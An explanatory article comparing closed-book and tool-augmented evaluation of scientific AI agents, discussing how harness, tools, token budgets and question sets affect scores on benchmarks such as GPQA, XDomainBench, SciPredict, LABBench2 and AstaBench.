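# Closed-book and tool-augmented evaluation of scientific AI agents

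## What it means to test an AI with or without tools

Researchers test scientific AI systems in two main ways. In a closed-book evaluation, the system gets only the question and the conversation so far, and must answer from what it learned in training. In a tool-augmented evaluation, it can first search the web, run code or operate scientific software, and in some cases it also receives results from a laboratory. The same system often scores differently on the two tests. Researchers disagree about which score better describes its scientific ability, and some would measure the contributions of the system and its tools separately.

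Every system of this kind has at its centre a large language model, a program that takes in text (and often images) and produces text. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which its developers set by training it on very large amounts of text. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from those weights without looking anything up.

A model on its own only produces text. To let it do anything else, developers place it inside a second program, which passes the model's requests to tools, feeds the results back and determines when to stop. This program is called the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. An agent is a model in a harness that lets it act, receive the result and act again. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, states that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness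 and the model together.

A model can receive information from outside its weights in several ways. Retrieval means fetching documents or passages, from the web or from a fixed collection, and adding them to the model's input. Outside memory consists of notes or records that the harness stores and supplies again later. An agent on a long task needs some form of this because the model retains nothing from one step to the next except what the harness puts back into its input, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. Laboratory feedback is the result of a physical experiment, usually one that the agent proposed. Unlike retrieval, it can supply a fact that nobody has yet written down.

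### One question under five conditions

Suppose a test asks an AI to rank three solvents, acetonitrile, propylene carbonate and dimethyl carbonate, by how well a solution of the same lithium salt conducts electricity in each, at the same concentration and temperature. Two properties of the solvent matter most. High permittivity weakens the attraction between the salt's positive and negative ions, so more of them are free to carry current. Low viscosity lets the ions move faster. Propylene carbonate has the highest permittivity of the three but is also the most viscous, so ranking the solvents requires weighing one property against the other. There are six possible orders, so a random guess has a one-in-six chance of being right.

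When a model works without tools, a correct ranking shows that its weights held enough information to produce the ranking, or that the model was lucky. It does not show how the model reached the answer. The model may have weighed permittivity against viscosity, or its training text may have included a table of these conductivities.

A code interpreter is a tool that runs programs the model writes. With one, the model can put numbers into a formula for conductivity and leave the arithmetic to the computer. The numbers and the choice of formula still come from parametric knowledge, so a correct answer shows that the model recalled usable values and picked a suitable formula. A wrong answer from faultless code may be due to a single misremembered value, such as a viscosity.

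An agent with literature search may find the answer in a published table. A correct ranking then shows that the agent found a relevant source and read it properly, which includes checking that the salt, concentration and temperature match those in the question. It is much weaker evidence that the model could have explained why the solvents differ.

Using a simulator requires other skills. A molecular dynamics program calculates how ions and solvent molecules move under the forces between them. The agent has to choose a description of those forces, the number of molecules and the length of the run, then calculate the conductivity from the ions' motion. A correct ranking is evidence that the agent did this well enough and that the simulator is accurate enough to distinguish the three solvents. An agent that makes sensible choices can still get the order wrong if the simulator is poor.

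In the last condition, a laboratory prepares the three solutions and returns a meter reading for each, so the agent only has to sort three numbers to rank them. The test can still examine how the agent handled the experiment, such as whether it asked for equal concentrations and a steady temperature, or noticed a reading that suggested a contaminated sample. A harder version would return readings for two of the solvents and leave the agent to predict the third.

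The grader sees the same correct ranking in all five cases. In practice, testers use a mix of conditions. In *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the testing company Artificial Analysis describes its composite index. Six of the nine component tests allow tools, including both tests in the science category.

### What a score depends on

It helps to write a score as a function of five things:

score = S(M, H, T, B, Q)

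M is the model, H the harness, T the set of tools, B the budget of time and tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), and Q the set of questions. In the solvent example only T was meant to change. The effect of a set of tools is then a subtraction, where ∅ stands for no tools at all:

effect of T = S(M, H, T, B, Q) − S(M, H, ∅, B, Q)

The difference shows the effect of the tools only if the other four terms are the same on both sides. If the agent with search also had ten times the token budget, the difference would include the effects of both search and budget, and a tester couldn't separate them using the two scores alone. To measure the effect of a single tool, a tester can remove only that tool and keep the rest, which is called a tool ablation.

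*AgentHop* (2026) tests agents that answer questions by following citations between scientific papers. It scores each of 19 models with its full set of tools and then with only the question and four options, and subtracts the second score from the first. It treats the difference as what the tools contribute beyond prior knowledge of the cited papers. Among models that gave valid answers without tools, those with lower closed-book scores gained more from tools. Models with more parametric knowledge already answered more questions correctly without retrieval, so a small difference doesn't necessarily mean that a model uses tools badly.

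The other four terms are hard to keep fixed, most obviously the harness. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, under a standard harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the effect of switching harness on a related test, SWE-bench Verified, at up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. However, these figures do not isolate H. Epoch AI notes that a harness also brings its own tools, so changing the harness often changes T too.

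Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that, for long tasks and models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model. The evidence on that is mixed. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models under three harnesses on all 642 of its tasks and found that the harness's effect was on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under one harness and 2.6 million under another, while GLM-5.3 used roughly the same number under all three. The size of the harness effect evidently depends on the model, so testers cannot subtract a standard correction. *MedicalHarness* (2026) deals with this by running every model under every harness several times. It then splits the variation in scores into parts due to the model, the harness, the particular pairing of the two, and differences between repeated runs of the same pair.

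Token budgets can also distort comparisons, though less visibly. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks for the UK AI Security Institute, with token budgets ten to a thousand times the usual ones on the five main benchmarks. One of these was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions across many subjects, which the models answered without tools. Published evaluations typically allow about 64,000 tokens per attempt on it. McFadyen and colleagues allowed five million, and scores kept rising well beyond the usual limit. Part of the gain came from letting models submit repeated answers, in one condition with feedback on whether each was correct, rather than from longer reasoning. Still, the result shows that closed-book scores can keep rising past the limit a tester chose. If a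 short closed-book run is compared with a long tool-augmented one, some of the apparent benefit of tools may come from the extra tokens.

Equal token budgets do not make tests with and without tools fully comparable, because search results and program output use up tokens that the model could otherwise spend on reasoning. Testers have to choose between matching the total tokens and letting each condition use as many as it needs, and they should report their choice.

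Some testers acknowledge where their control is incomplete. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) gave eleven models web search, and ten of them also a code interpreter, on the same questions and images they had been given without tools. It took the closed-book scores from its main leaderboard and warns that the interfaces may have differed between the runs. M and Q were therefore the same in both conditions, but H may not have been.

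### From open-book questions to GPQA

The terms come from research on answering factual questions. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) describes DrQA, a system that searched more than five million Wikipedia articles for answers. Its retriever picked the five articles whose words and word pairs best matched the question. Its reader, a neural network, then marked the stretch of text most likely to be the answer.

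Chen and colleagues also measured how much accuracy fell at each stage. Given the paragraph that contained the answer, the reader matched the answer exactly 69.5% of the time. This fell to 49.4% when it was given the right article but not the paragraph, and to 27.1% when it had all of Wikipedia to search. Failed searches explain only part of the drop, since the retriever's five articles contained the answer text for 77.8% of the questions. The reader often chose sentences that were on the right topic but did not contain the answer. Some questions were also ambiguous without the paragraph they had been written about.

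Three years later, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, trained models of several sizes to answer from the question alone, with no encyclopedia to consult. They compared systems like DrQA to a student in an open-book exam and called their own task "closed-book question answering". On TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, the score rose from 29.1 for a model with 220 million parameters to 50.1 for one with 11 billion. Extra training on filling in missing names and dates raised the larger model's score to 60.5. Their best closed-book model scored slightly higher than the best retrieval system in their comparison on one set of web queries (42.8 to 42.4) and lower on another (35.2 to 41.5). Their tests measured stored facts, and they described the questions as mostly trivia. They named tests of reasoning as a next step, so closed-book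 tests came to be used to isolate reasoning only later.

GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in November 2023, brought the distinction to graduate-level science. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-option multiple-choice questions to be "Google-proof", meaning that a web search should not be enough to answer them. Rein's team tested this on skilled people from outside the field, giving them unrestricted web access. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts that they spent over 30 minutes per question on average and got 34% right, where guessing would give 25%. Specialists with a PhD in the field, or working towards one, got 65%, or 74% after discounting questions they later recognised as flawed. The team also ran GPT-4, then among the strongest models, with and without web access, and the figure usually quoted for it is 39%.

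*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 reached 92% on GPQA two years after the benchmark's release. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* ranks GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%. Vals AI, another testing company, lists a top score of 95.45% in its *GPQA Diamond* as of September 2026, and no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated. Both leaderboards use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, so 95.45% means 189 right and nine wrong. The test is closed-book in this form. Vals AI's prompt contains the question, the options and an instruction to reason step by step.

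Comparing the 96.3% with the 34% that people scored with full web access changes Q as well as T. The human figures, which Artificial Analysis prints next to the model scores, are for the full set of 448 questions. The Diamond questions are only those that the specialists answered correctly and most of the outsiders did not.

Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of only 198 questions, also need their conditions stated. Epoch AI ran an open model on it with different prompts and sampling settings and got averages from 74% to 80%. That spread was not statistically significant, and repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much. How refusals are scored can matter far more. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that declines some scientific questions as a precaution, scored 93.18% when Vals AI passed the refused questions to an older model,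 Claude Opus 4.8, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

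## The case for testing the model without tools

Scientists who use an AI model can usually let it search the web and run code, so a test that forbids both needs a justification. Gong, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the fullest one in *XDomainBench*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML. Their benchmark consists of scientific conversations in which later questions build on earlier ones and may draw on several fields at once. The test is closed-book, with no retrieval tools, external memory or laboratory feedback. Gong and colleagues want to see how well a model can reason across fields over several turns with no outside help, and they acknowledge that their scores do not show how well an agent would do with its tools.

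Supporters of testing without tools argue that an agent's score confounds the model's ability with the quality of its retriever, the design of its tools, and how the harness manages memory and orders the work. If an agent gets the fourth question in a conversation wrong, it may have lost track of its own earlier answers, or the search engine may have returned a misleading page. Removing search rules out the misleading page. Search can also hide a failure. An agent that looks up every intermediate result may never carry an early mistake forward, and then the tester learns little about whether the model can keep a long argument consistent.

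For the same reason, Gong and colleagues kept their harness simple. It sends every model the same brief instructions and the transcript so far. When a transcript grows too long for a model, the harness drops the oldest exchanges rather than summarising them, because a summariser would be another component affecting the score.

### How XDomainBench works

XDomainBench contains 8,598 conversations of about six questions each. They cover 20 domains, including physics, medicine, economics, law and sport, so "scientific" is meant loosely. Each conversation involves one to four domains. Gong and colleagues combined domains whose questions were similar in meaning, which gave 24 pairs (such as biology and medicine), 10 triples and 8 sets of four.

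The dataset started from 14,823 existing questions, most of them from public collections such as TriviaQA. Language models then wrote new questions to a specification for each turn of the conversation. The specification included a difficulty score between 0 and 1, which could stay level, rise, fall, fluctuate or spike during a session. For sessions with several domains, it also set each domain's weight in the question, for example 60% biology and 40% medicine. Three models checked the results, and the program rewrote questions that missed their targets. Six PhD students inspected half of the dataset and found problems in 0.4% of the samples.

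With these controls, testers can relate a failure to what happened earlier in the session. Gong and colleagues look for a steady decline in accuracy after some point, sudden drops, and answers that rely on the wrong domain. Sessions that started hard and became easier often showed the steady decline, which suggests that early mistakes led to wrong answers on later, easier questions. An agent that could look up the right intermediate answer might have recovered, and the results would then not have shown the decline.

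The main scores measure word overlap. Recall is the share of words in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer. F1 also accounts for how many of the model's words appear in the reference, so it penalises padding. A session counts as a success if its average recall is at least 0.5.

### What happens as domains are added

The paper's headline result is a fall in session success from 38.7% to 27.1%, which Gong and colleagues describe as a fall in accuracy. The figures are averages over six large models (including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) on the problems the paper calls deterministic. The pattern is different for other groups of models and for the problems the paper calls open-world.

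| Session success (%) | 1 domain | 2 domains | 3 domains | 4 domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large models, deterministic | 38.7 | 28.1 | 26.7 | 27.1 |
| Small models, deterministic | 32.3 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 25.9 |
| Mixture-of-experts models, deterministic | 82.1 | 48.8 | 50.2 | 42.0 |
| Large models, open-world | 32.1 | 25.1 | 20.8 | 27.9 |
| Small models, open-world | 15.9 | 24.0 | 14.8 | 20.3 |
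| Mixture-of-experts models, open-world | 40.7 | 32.0 | 50.0 | 48.5 |

For large models on deterministic problems, nearly all of the decline in performance comes between one domain and two, which does not fit the paper's statement that the decline speeds up as domains are added. On open-world problems, the small models and the mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of their network for each token) did better with four domains than with one, though the mixture-of-experts group has only two models.

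Other measures support the benchmark's main claim more firmly. For large models on deterministic problems, recall fell at every step, from 28.8% to 18.2% overall, and F1 fell from 19.8% to 5.6%. Gong and colleagues also had language models grade the answers by meaning. Across all the models, that score fell from 37.1% with one domain to 33.0%, 29.0% and then 26.8%, so strict word matching cannot explain the decline.

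Another weakness of comparing one domain with four is that the subjects change too, because mathematics, computer science, law, sport and technology appear only in single-domain sessions. The best evidence therefore comes from a paired comparison, in which Gong and colleagues compared the first question of each combined session with the single-domain questions used to make it. On average, recall was lower by a relative 16.9% for pairs, 30.7% for triples and 26.1% for sets of four. Some combinations scored higher than their separate questions, including biology with medicine, which scored 42.4% higher. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the original questions came mostly from public datasets that the models may have seen in training, while the combined questions were new.

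Some of the rankings are also odd. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, succeeded in 74.6% of single-domain sessions on deterministic problems, compared with 42.5% for GPT-5.2. Their F1 scores there were almost equal (22.4% and 22.0%), so part of Mixtral's lead may come from longer answers, which do not lower recall. That would not explain the four-domain sessions, where Mixtral also led clearly on F1. The prompts may have contributed, because models were instructed to give only the final answer, without writing out intermediate steps.

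### What other tests leave out, and why

Three other well-known science tests usually appear in the closed-book category, though their rules and reasons differ.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues created *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) as a harder exam because leading models already scored over 90% on popular older ones. Nearly 1,000 contributors helped produce its 2,500 questions, which cover more than a hundred subjects and have short answers that a program can check. Nature later published the work as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). According to *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of how much models' reasoning varies between runs, the exam is closed-book by design and does not permit external tools. Phan and colleagues' account of their evaluation specifies a prompt, a judge model and the model versions, but does not mention tools.

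Phan and colleagues dealt with search through their choice of questions. Contributors had to write questions that a simple web search could not answer. After the release, Phan and colleagues ran models with search and flagged every question that a model got right with search and wrong without it. They then checked the flagged questions by hand and removed those whose answers were easy to find. Testing a model with search therefore breaks no rule in the original paper, but the score measures something different from a score without search.

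Wang and colleagues say they ran the models "without browsing" on FrontierScience, OpenAI's test of expert-level science. They do not explain why, and they do not mention code tools. The closest OpenAI comes to giving a reason is in its announcement, *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025), which places reasoning "at the core of scientific work". The published test has 100 short-answer questions written by science olympiad medallists and coaches, and 60 open-ended research problems written by scientists who have a PhD or are working towards one. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the short-answer questions and 25% on the research problems.

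Leaving out search makes more sense for the olympiad set than for the research problems. Writers of the olympiad problems had to supply every variable and unit that the answer needs, so a solver should have little to look up. Each research problem should take a researcher at least three to five hours, and few researchers would work that long without consulting a paper. Wang and colleagues found that models failed through faulty logic, calculation errors, factual mistakes and poor understanding of niche concepts. Code might have prevented some of the calculation errors, and search some of the factual mistakes.

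*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest reason for a ban. The test describes 405 real experiments in physics, chemistry and biology and asks models to predict the results. All the experiments come from papers published after March 31, 2025, later than the training data of the models Sehwag and colleagues meant to test. They disabled web search because a model could otherwise find the original paper and look up the result instead of predicting it. They banned only search, and their reason would not rule out a code interpreter or a search engine limited to papers from before the experiment.

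By comparison, Gong and colleagues' rule is a choice of scope. They have a principled reason for it, but they also name retrieval and tools as possible extensions for future versions of XDomainBench. Wang and colleagues may have acted on principle or simply chosen the easier set-up. They say their problems are constrained partly because they wanted answers that a program can grade.

### How well the arguments hold up

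Testing without tools makes a wrong answer easier to trace, because the tester has to consider only the model, the prompt, the question and the grading, and not a search engine or a simulator. In SciPredict, Sehwag and colleagues had experts list the background facts relevant to each experiment, then quizzed the models on those facts. Every model knew more than 70% of them. Yet most models predicted the experiments' results better when the prompt restated all the facts than when it gave only the ones they did not know. Some wrong predictions therefore happened because the model failed to use what it knew. With live search, it would have been hard to tell whether a model had known a fact or had just found it.

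Finding the cause inside the model is harder. Sehwag and colleagues had a language model label the errors in wrong answers. On average, 80.1% of wrong answers contained a factual or extraction error and 87.4% contained a logical one, so at least two-thirds contained both. The labels do not show which error made the answer wrong. Gong and colleagues list familiarity with a domain, sensitivity to the prompt and the way a model samples its output as possible alternatives to their own diagnosis. A forgotten constant or a slip in arithmetic can also look like poor reasoning.

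A closed-book question is a fixed piece of text, so another tester can ask the same question a year later. The answers can still vary. Phan and colleagues accepted an exact-answer question only if every model in an initial check, including GPT-4o and o1, got it wrong. On the finished exam, GPT-4o still scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. This may be partly because multiple-choice questions were accepted even if one model got them right, but Phan and colleagues also blame noise in the models' output. Wang and colleagues dealt with such noise by averaging scores over 20 runs of the olympiad set and 30 of the research set.

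The model may also become unavailable. Phan and colleagues' first results included a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking that Google later deprecated, and their updated paper uses a newer one. The questions in a closed-book test stay the same, but an exact rerun also needs the same weights and settings, which usually requires an open model.

Testing without tools is reasonable on practical grounds because the test is easier to repeat, though Gong and colleagues do not make this argument. Running some of the 160 published FrontierScience questions 20 times and the rest 30 times produces 3,800 answers per model. Collecting that many would be much harder if each attempt needed hours of simulation. Repeated runs make it easier to distinguish a real difference between models from luck.

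The saving is smaller for models that reason at length. McFadyen and colleagues' limit of five million tokens per attempt on Humanity's Last Exam would allow up to 12.5 billion tokens for a single pass through all 2,500 questions. Removing tools also doesn't reduce the cost of writing a good test. SciPredict cost $336,000 and took 7,380 hours of expert time, or about 18 hours per question, and Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes to its contributors.

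A closed-book test does not change when web pages do. If a test relies on the live web, someone may publish the answer to a question, or a page that one model used may be gone when the next model takes the test. Closed-book questions can still leak into training data, however. SciPredict's cutoff prevents this only for models trained before its source papers appeared, and later models may have been trained on those papers. Phan et al. and Wang et al. both keep some questions private so that they can look for signs of such leaks.

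This argument also does not justify a full ban on tools, because the instability comes from the live web. A code interpreter needs no internet connection, and agents can all search the same frozen collection of papers. Testers who worry only about instability could remove access to the live web and keep every other tool.

*SciAgent* (2025) objects that leading models increasingly "blur parametric vs. tool-augmented competence". Banning tools puts a model that searches the web by default on the same footing as one that does not. Gong and colleagues also chose not to tune prompts for individual models, which removes another source of advantage.

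Equal access to tools is worth having, but it does not by itself make a ranking fair, because other inequalities remain. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 at a higher reasoning setting than the other reasoning models, and its score on the olympiad set ranged from 67.5% to 77.1% depending on how much it reasoned. They also discarded or changed questions that OpenAI's internal models answered well, which they expect made the test harder for those models than for others. Phan and colleagues' filter had a similar effect on the models they used for it.

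Attribution is the strongest of the five arguments because it is the only one that requires testing the model alone. Testers could get most of the other benefits with fixed tools, a frozen set of documents and a shared harness, though this would cost more.

### Whether a test has to resemble the job

One objection to closed-book testing is that scientists never work from memory alone, without literature or computers, so a closed-book score describes a situation that never arises in research.

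The usual defence of testing without tools is that a diagnostic test does not have to resemble the job. A cardiologist puts a patient on a treadmill to see how the heart copes with exertion, whether or not the patient ever runs. Gong and colleagues make this kind of claim when they call XDomainBench "a diagnostic benchmark rather than a complete simulator of scientific discovery". *OpenProblemBench* (2026), which tests AI on unsolved problems in theoretical science, describes FrontierScience and similar tests as measuring "demanding prerequisites for research". Phan and colleagues warn that a high score on their exam "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities".

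This defence of closed-book testing works only if the ability being tested is a prerequisite for research and still matters once the model has tools. Keeping constraints from chemistry and physics consistent over a long conversation probably meets both conditions, because an agent has to know what to search for and how the results fit together, but remembering a boiling point probably doesn't. Doctors trust treadmill tests because they have compared the results with later heart disease. A similar check for XDomainBench would test whether models that do well on it also do better research when they have tools. Gong and colleagues do not report such a comparison, so it is still an assumption that the benchmark predicts research ability.

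The objection has less force against SciPredict. Researchers do have to guess how an experiment will turn out before they pay for it, and they cannot look up a result that does not exist yet. They would normally have read the earlier literature, but supplying the relevant background in one version of the test raised accuracy by only about three percentage points on average. Models got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts about 20%.

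The experts were much better than the models at judging which outcomes they could predict. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they thought impossible to answer without doing the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they thought most predictable. The models' own ratings had almost no relation to their accuracy, so a laboratory that used such a model to choose its experiments would not know which predictions to trust. Sehwag and colleagues found this weakness without giving the models any tools.

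## The case for testing the whole agent with its tools

The case for testing an agent with its tools starts from how scientists use AI. A biologist who asks for the dose used in a clinical trial wants the right number, whether the system remembers it or looks it up. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) is based on the premise that a useful model has to perform real research tasks reliably. On this view, a closed-book score describes only one component of a system.

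A closed-book ranking can also mislead someone choosing between systems. Edison Scientific, the company behind the *LABBench2* benchmark, publishes a leaderboard that lists five models in two conditions.

| Mean score (%) | No tools | Tools and high effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 34.5 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.2 | 58.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 56.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.9 | 51.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.5 | 47.1 |

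Gemini 3 Pro leads without tools, but GPT-5.2 rises from fourth to first with them. The gains of 15 to 26 points are not due to tools alone, because the runs with tools also used a higher reasoning setting. Those runs also left out one of the 15 sub-benchmarks for all five models. These differences matter more to a researcher measuring what search contributes than to a laboratory choosing a system, because the laboratory would turn on both the tools and the higher setting.

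Some failures become obvious only when an agent does a whole job. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) gave agents research projects that ran from an idea to a written report, with about ten steps each. The better agents completed up to 70% of the steps on average. If each step succeeded 70% of the time, independently of the others, all ten would succeed only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03). The best end-to-end agent finished every step in 1% of projects, which is a more useful figure than the 70% for a scientist who needs a finished project.

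### From LAB-Bench to LABBench2

The research organisation FutureHouse released LAB-Bench, the predecessor of LABBench2, in 2024. It used multiple-choice questions to test practical biology tasks, such as finding facts in papers, reading figures, correcting laboratory protocols and working with DNA sequences. The models received figures as image files and sequences as text in the prompt. FutureHouse's announcement, *LAB-Bench*, attributes some of the models' low scores to missing infrastructure. The models had no tools, whereas the human experts could use any they liked.

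The hardest part was a set of 41 "cloning scenarios", problems about splicing pieces of DNA together. FutureHouse expected each to take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes, and thought an AI that solved them with high accuracy would probably be a valuable assistant. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* later reported that the top models beat the expert baseline on these scenarios without any tools. It added that most benchmarks still measure what models know rather than what they can do.

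Laurent and colleagues say LAB-Bench made several concessions. It used multiple choice to make grading easier and put DNA sequences in the prompt for models that could not yet handle files. It also showed figures on their own, which was unrealistic because a scientist normally has to find a figure in a paper. The new benchmark removes most of these aids. Answers are open-ended, so a model can't pick the most plausible option from a list, and many tasks require it to open a file or find the source itself.

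Open answers are harder to grade. For questions about papers, a second language model compares the answer with a reference. That would not work for a task such as designing primers, the short pieces of DNA that mark out the stretch a laboratory wants to copy, because many different designs are valid. Laurent and colleagues therefore wrote programs that simulate the copying reaction with the proposed primers and check the product. The new cloning tasks require a complete protocol, with every reagent and step written in a simple formal language that a program can run.

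LABBench2 has 1,912 tasks but only about 1,500 distinct questions, because it counts each figure and table question three times. People who had or were working towards a PhD in biology or a related field wrote most of the literature questions. They were told to make each question answerable only from its source, so a figure question, for instance, should not be answerable from the text of the same paper. For the database questions, Laurent and colleagues used a language model to identify the data sources behind 1,000 recent preprints, then added experts' suggestions, for a total of 43 sources.

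Accuracy was between 26% and 46% lower than on the matching parts of LAB-Bench, depending on the model and task type. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to open answers and more realistic settings. Many of the questions are also new, so the comparison cannot show how much each change contributed.

### One figure in three settings

The figure and table questions come in three versions. In the image version, the model receives the figure and has to read it. In the paper version, it receives the whole PDF, so it also has to find the right figure and ignore the surrounding text. In the retrieval version, it receives only the question, so it has to find the paper too.

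GPT-5.2 has the best score on all three versions of the figure questions. It got 66.3% when given the image, 64.4% when given the paper and 42.6% when it had to find the paper. Each version has 101 questions, so that is 67, 65 and 43 right answers. It got two fewer right when it had to locate the figure in the paper, which could easily be chance, and another 22 fewer when it also had to find the paper. It got about a third of the questions wrong even when given the image, and a search engine would not help with those.

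Tables are easier to read. The best scores on them were 95.0% with the image, 88.0% with the paper and 70.0% with retrieval. A different model led in each setting, so the gaps don't measure how much any one model's score changes between settings.

The three versions partly address the complaint that an agent's mistakes are impossible to trace. Chen and colleagues had separated DrQA's search errors from its reading errors in a similar way. Laurent (2026), announcing *LABBench2*, says that some material is supplied directly to show how far retrieval limits performance. A tester can therefore isolate the search step without testing the model closed-book. The method is still coarse, because a wrong answer in the retrieval version may come from finding the wrong paper or from misreading the right one.

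### Where tools helped and where they did not

The best scores on Edison Scientific's leaderboard differ widely between families of tasks.

| Family | Tasks | What the model has to do | Best score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrialQA | 120 | Find a fact in a clinical trial record | 93.3 |
| PatentQA | 121 | Find a fact in a patent | 90.9 |
| SourceQuality | 150 | Explain why experts excluded a study from a review | 90.0 |
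| LitQA3 | 168 | Find a fact in the full text of a paper | 85.1 |
| TableQA2 (retrieval) | 100 | Find a paper and read a table in it | 70.0 |
| ProtocolQA2 | 125 | Spot an error planted in a laboratory protocol | 61.6 |
| DbQA2 | 86 | Extract a record from a biological database | 45.3 |
| SeqQA2 | 400 | Analyse or design biological sequences | 44.2 |
| FigQA2 (retrieval) | 101 | Find a paper and read a figure in it | 42.6 |
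| SuppQA2 | 125 | Find a fact in a paper's supplementary files | 36.8 |
| CloningQA | 14 | Design a complete cloning protocol | 35.7 |

Laurent and colleagues found that search and code helped agents most clearly on questions about papers, patents and trials. The gain is partly due to the test's design, because they wrote these questions to be unanswerable without the source. The high scores with tools are more informative than the gain, since they show that agents can usually find the one right document and extract a fact from it.

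Supplementary files were much harder. Tools raised scores, but the scores stayed well below those for the main text of papers. Laurent and colleagues suspect the variety of formats is the cause, because the answer may be in a PDF, a spreadsheet, a data file or a figure.

Agents struggled with databases even when they had tools. The *LABBench2* page in Inspect Evals, a public catalogue of AI tests, lists GPT-5.2's original score without tools as 7.0%. Gemini 3 Pro has the best score on the leaderboard and still gets more than half the questions wrong. After reaching a database's website, an agent still has to work out how the database organises its records and choose between entries with similar names.

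Sequence tasks show most clearly why some abilities need testing with tools. Many of the operations are simple in principle, but a single wrong letter spoils the result, and biologists have long used software for them. Tools raised scores on sequences and cloning so much that Laurent and colleagues call them a "great equalizer" between models. The gains were especially large for calculations, such as finding the share of G and C bases in a sequence, but primer design remained one of the weakest skills.

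Models usually did slightly better with a sequence in the prompt than in a file. In the cloning tasks, however, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did better with files when they had tools. The sequences in those tasks are often 3,000 letters or longer, and a program can read a file without the model copying out the letters. When models had to fetch a sequence from a database themselves, they did very badly even with tools.

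The cloning scores deserve less weight than the others. There are only 14 tasks, so each one is worth seven points. Inspect Evals also reports a later run in which GPT-5.2 declined about 40% of them on biosecurity grounds. Edison Scientific's overall mean gives every sub-benchmark equal weight, so the 14 cloning tasks count as much as the 168 literature questions.

These results come from models of late 2025 and early 2026, and Edison Scientific's *Edison Advances* page dates the last leaderboard update to March 2026. Scores published since then are much higher. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card from August, lists four newer models at between 76.1% and 82.1% on LABBench2. Models may therefore have improved on the weak points that Laurent and colleagues found, but a single overall score per model does not show which ones.

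### AstaBench's shared library and price list

An agent that finds better papers than its rival may have searched more cleverly or just had a better search engine. AstaBench, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), addresses this by supplying the tools along with the questions. It has more than 2,400 problems in four areas: understanding literature, writing and running code, analysing data, and carrying out whole research projects. Some of the literature problems come from real users' requests to Asta, Ai2's research assistant.

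For literature tasks, the standard tool is a large collection of scientific papers with eight search functions. An agent can search for passages, follow citations or list an author's other work. Each search task has a cut-off date, and the tool hides anything published on or after it. For one set of biology questions, the date is October 17, 2024. An agent tested years later can search the same literature as the first agents, and newer papers cannot change or reveal the right answer. A newer model may still have learned the answer in training, as with closed-book questions.

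For coding and data analysis, agents get a computational notebook where they can run Python in small steps and keep earlier results in memory. Each step times out after five minutes by default. The notebook runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that is the same for every agent that uses it.

AstaBench also reports cost beside accuracy, because an agent can often score higher by spending more. An agent that answers each question ten times and submits the most common answer may get more questions right, but it costs ten times as much to run, and a leaderboard that shows only accuracy would make it look simply better. Bragg and colleagues record each agent's model usage and convert it to dollars with one frozen price list. If they update the list, they recalculate every agent's cost, so a price cut by one company does not make newer entries look more efficient than older ones.

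The first results date from 2025 and cover 57 agents in 22 classes, where a class is a type of agent that may run on different models. Only 18 could attempt every kind of task. Ai2's own Asta v0 came first with 53.0%, followed by ReAct with GPT-5 at 44.0%. ReAct is a simple general-purpose loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result before its next step. Agents did best on literature tasks, and none scored above 34% on data analysis.

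ReAct with the smaller GPT-5 mini scored 32% for about four cents per problem, less than a tenth of the cost of the best performers. Gemini Flash and Llama Scout cost between 3 and 25 times less per token than o3 or Claude Sonnet, but they often took more steps or got stuck in loops, so a ReAct agent running on them could cost twice as much per problem and still score lower. Neither the price per token nor a closed-book test would have revealed this.

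Asta v0's dollar cost per problem does not include the engineering work needed to build it. Bragg and colleagues note that Asta v0 took far more of this work than a general agent.

### What standard tools can and cannot fix

The main objection to scoring whole agents is that the score depends on the combination of model, harness, tools and budget. A laboratory that uses a different search engine, or puts the same model in its own harness, does not know what score to expect. In the notation of the first section, AstaBench can fix the tools (T) and the questions (Q). It reports cost but does not fix the budget (B), and it still tests the model (M) and harness (H) together.

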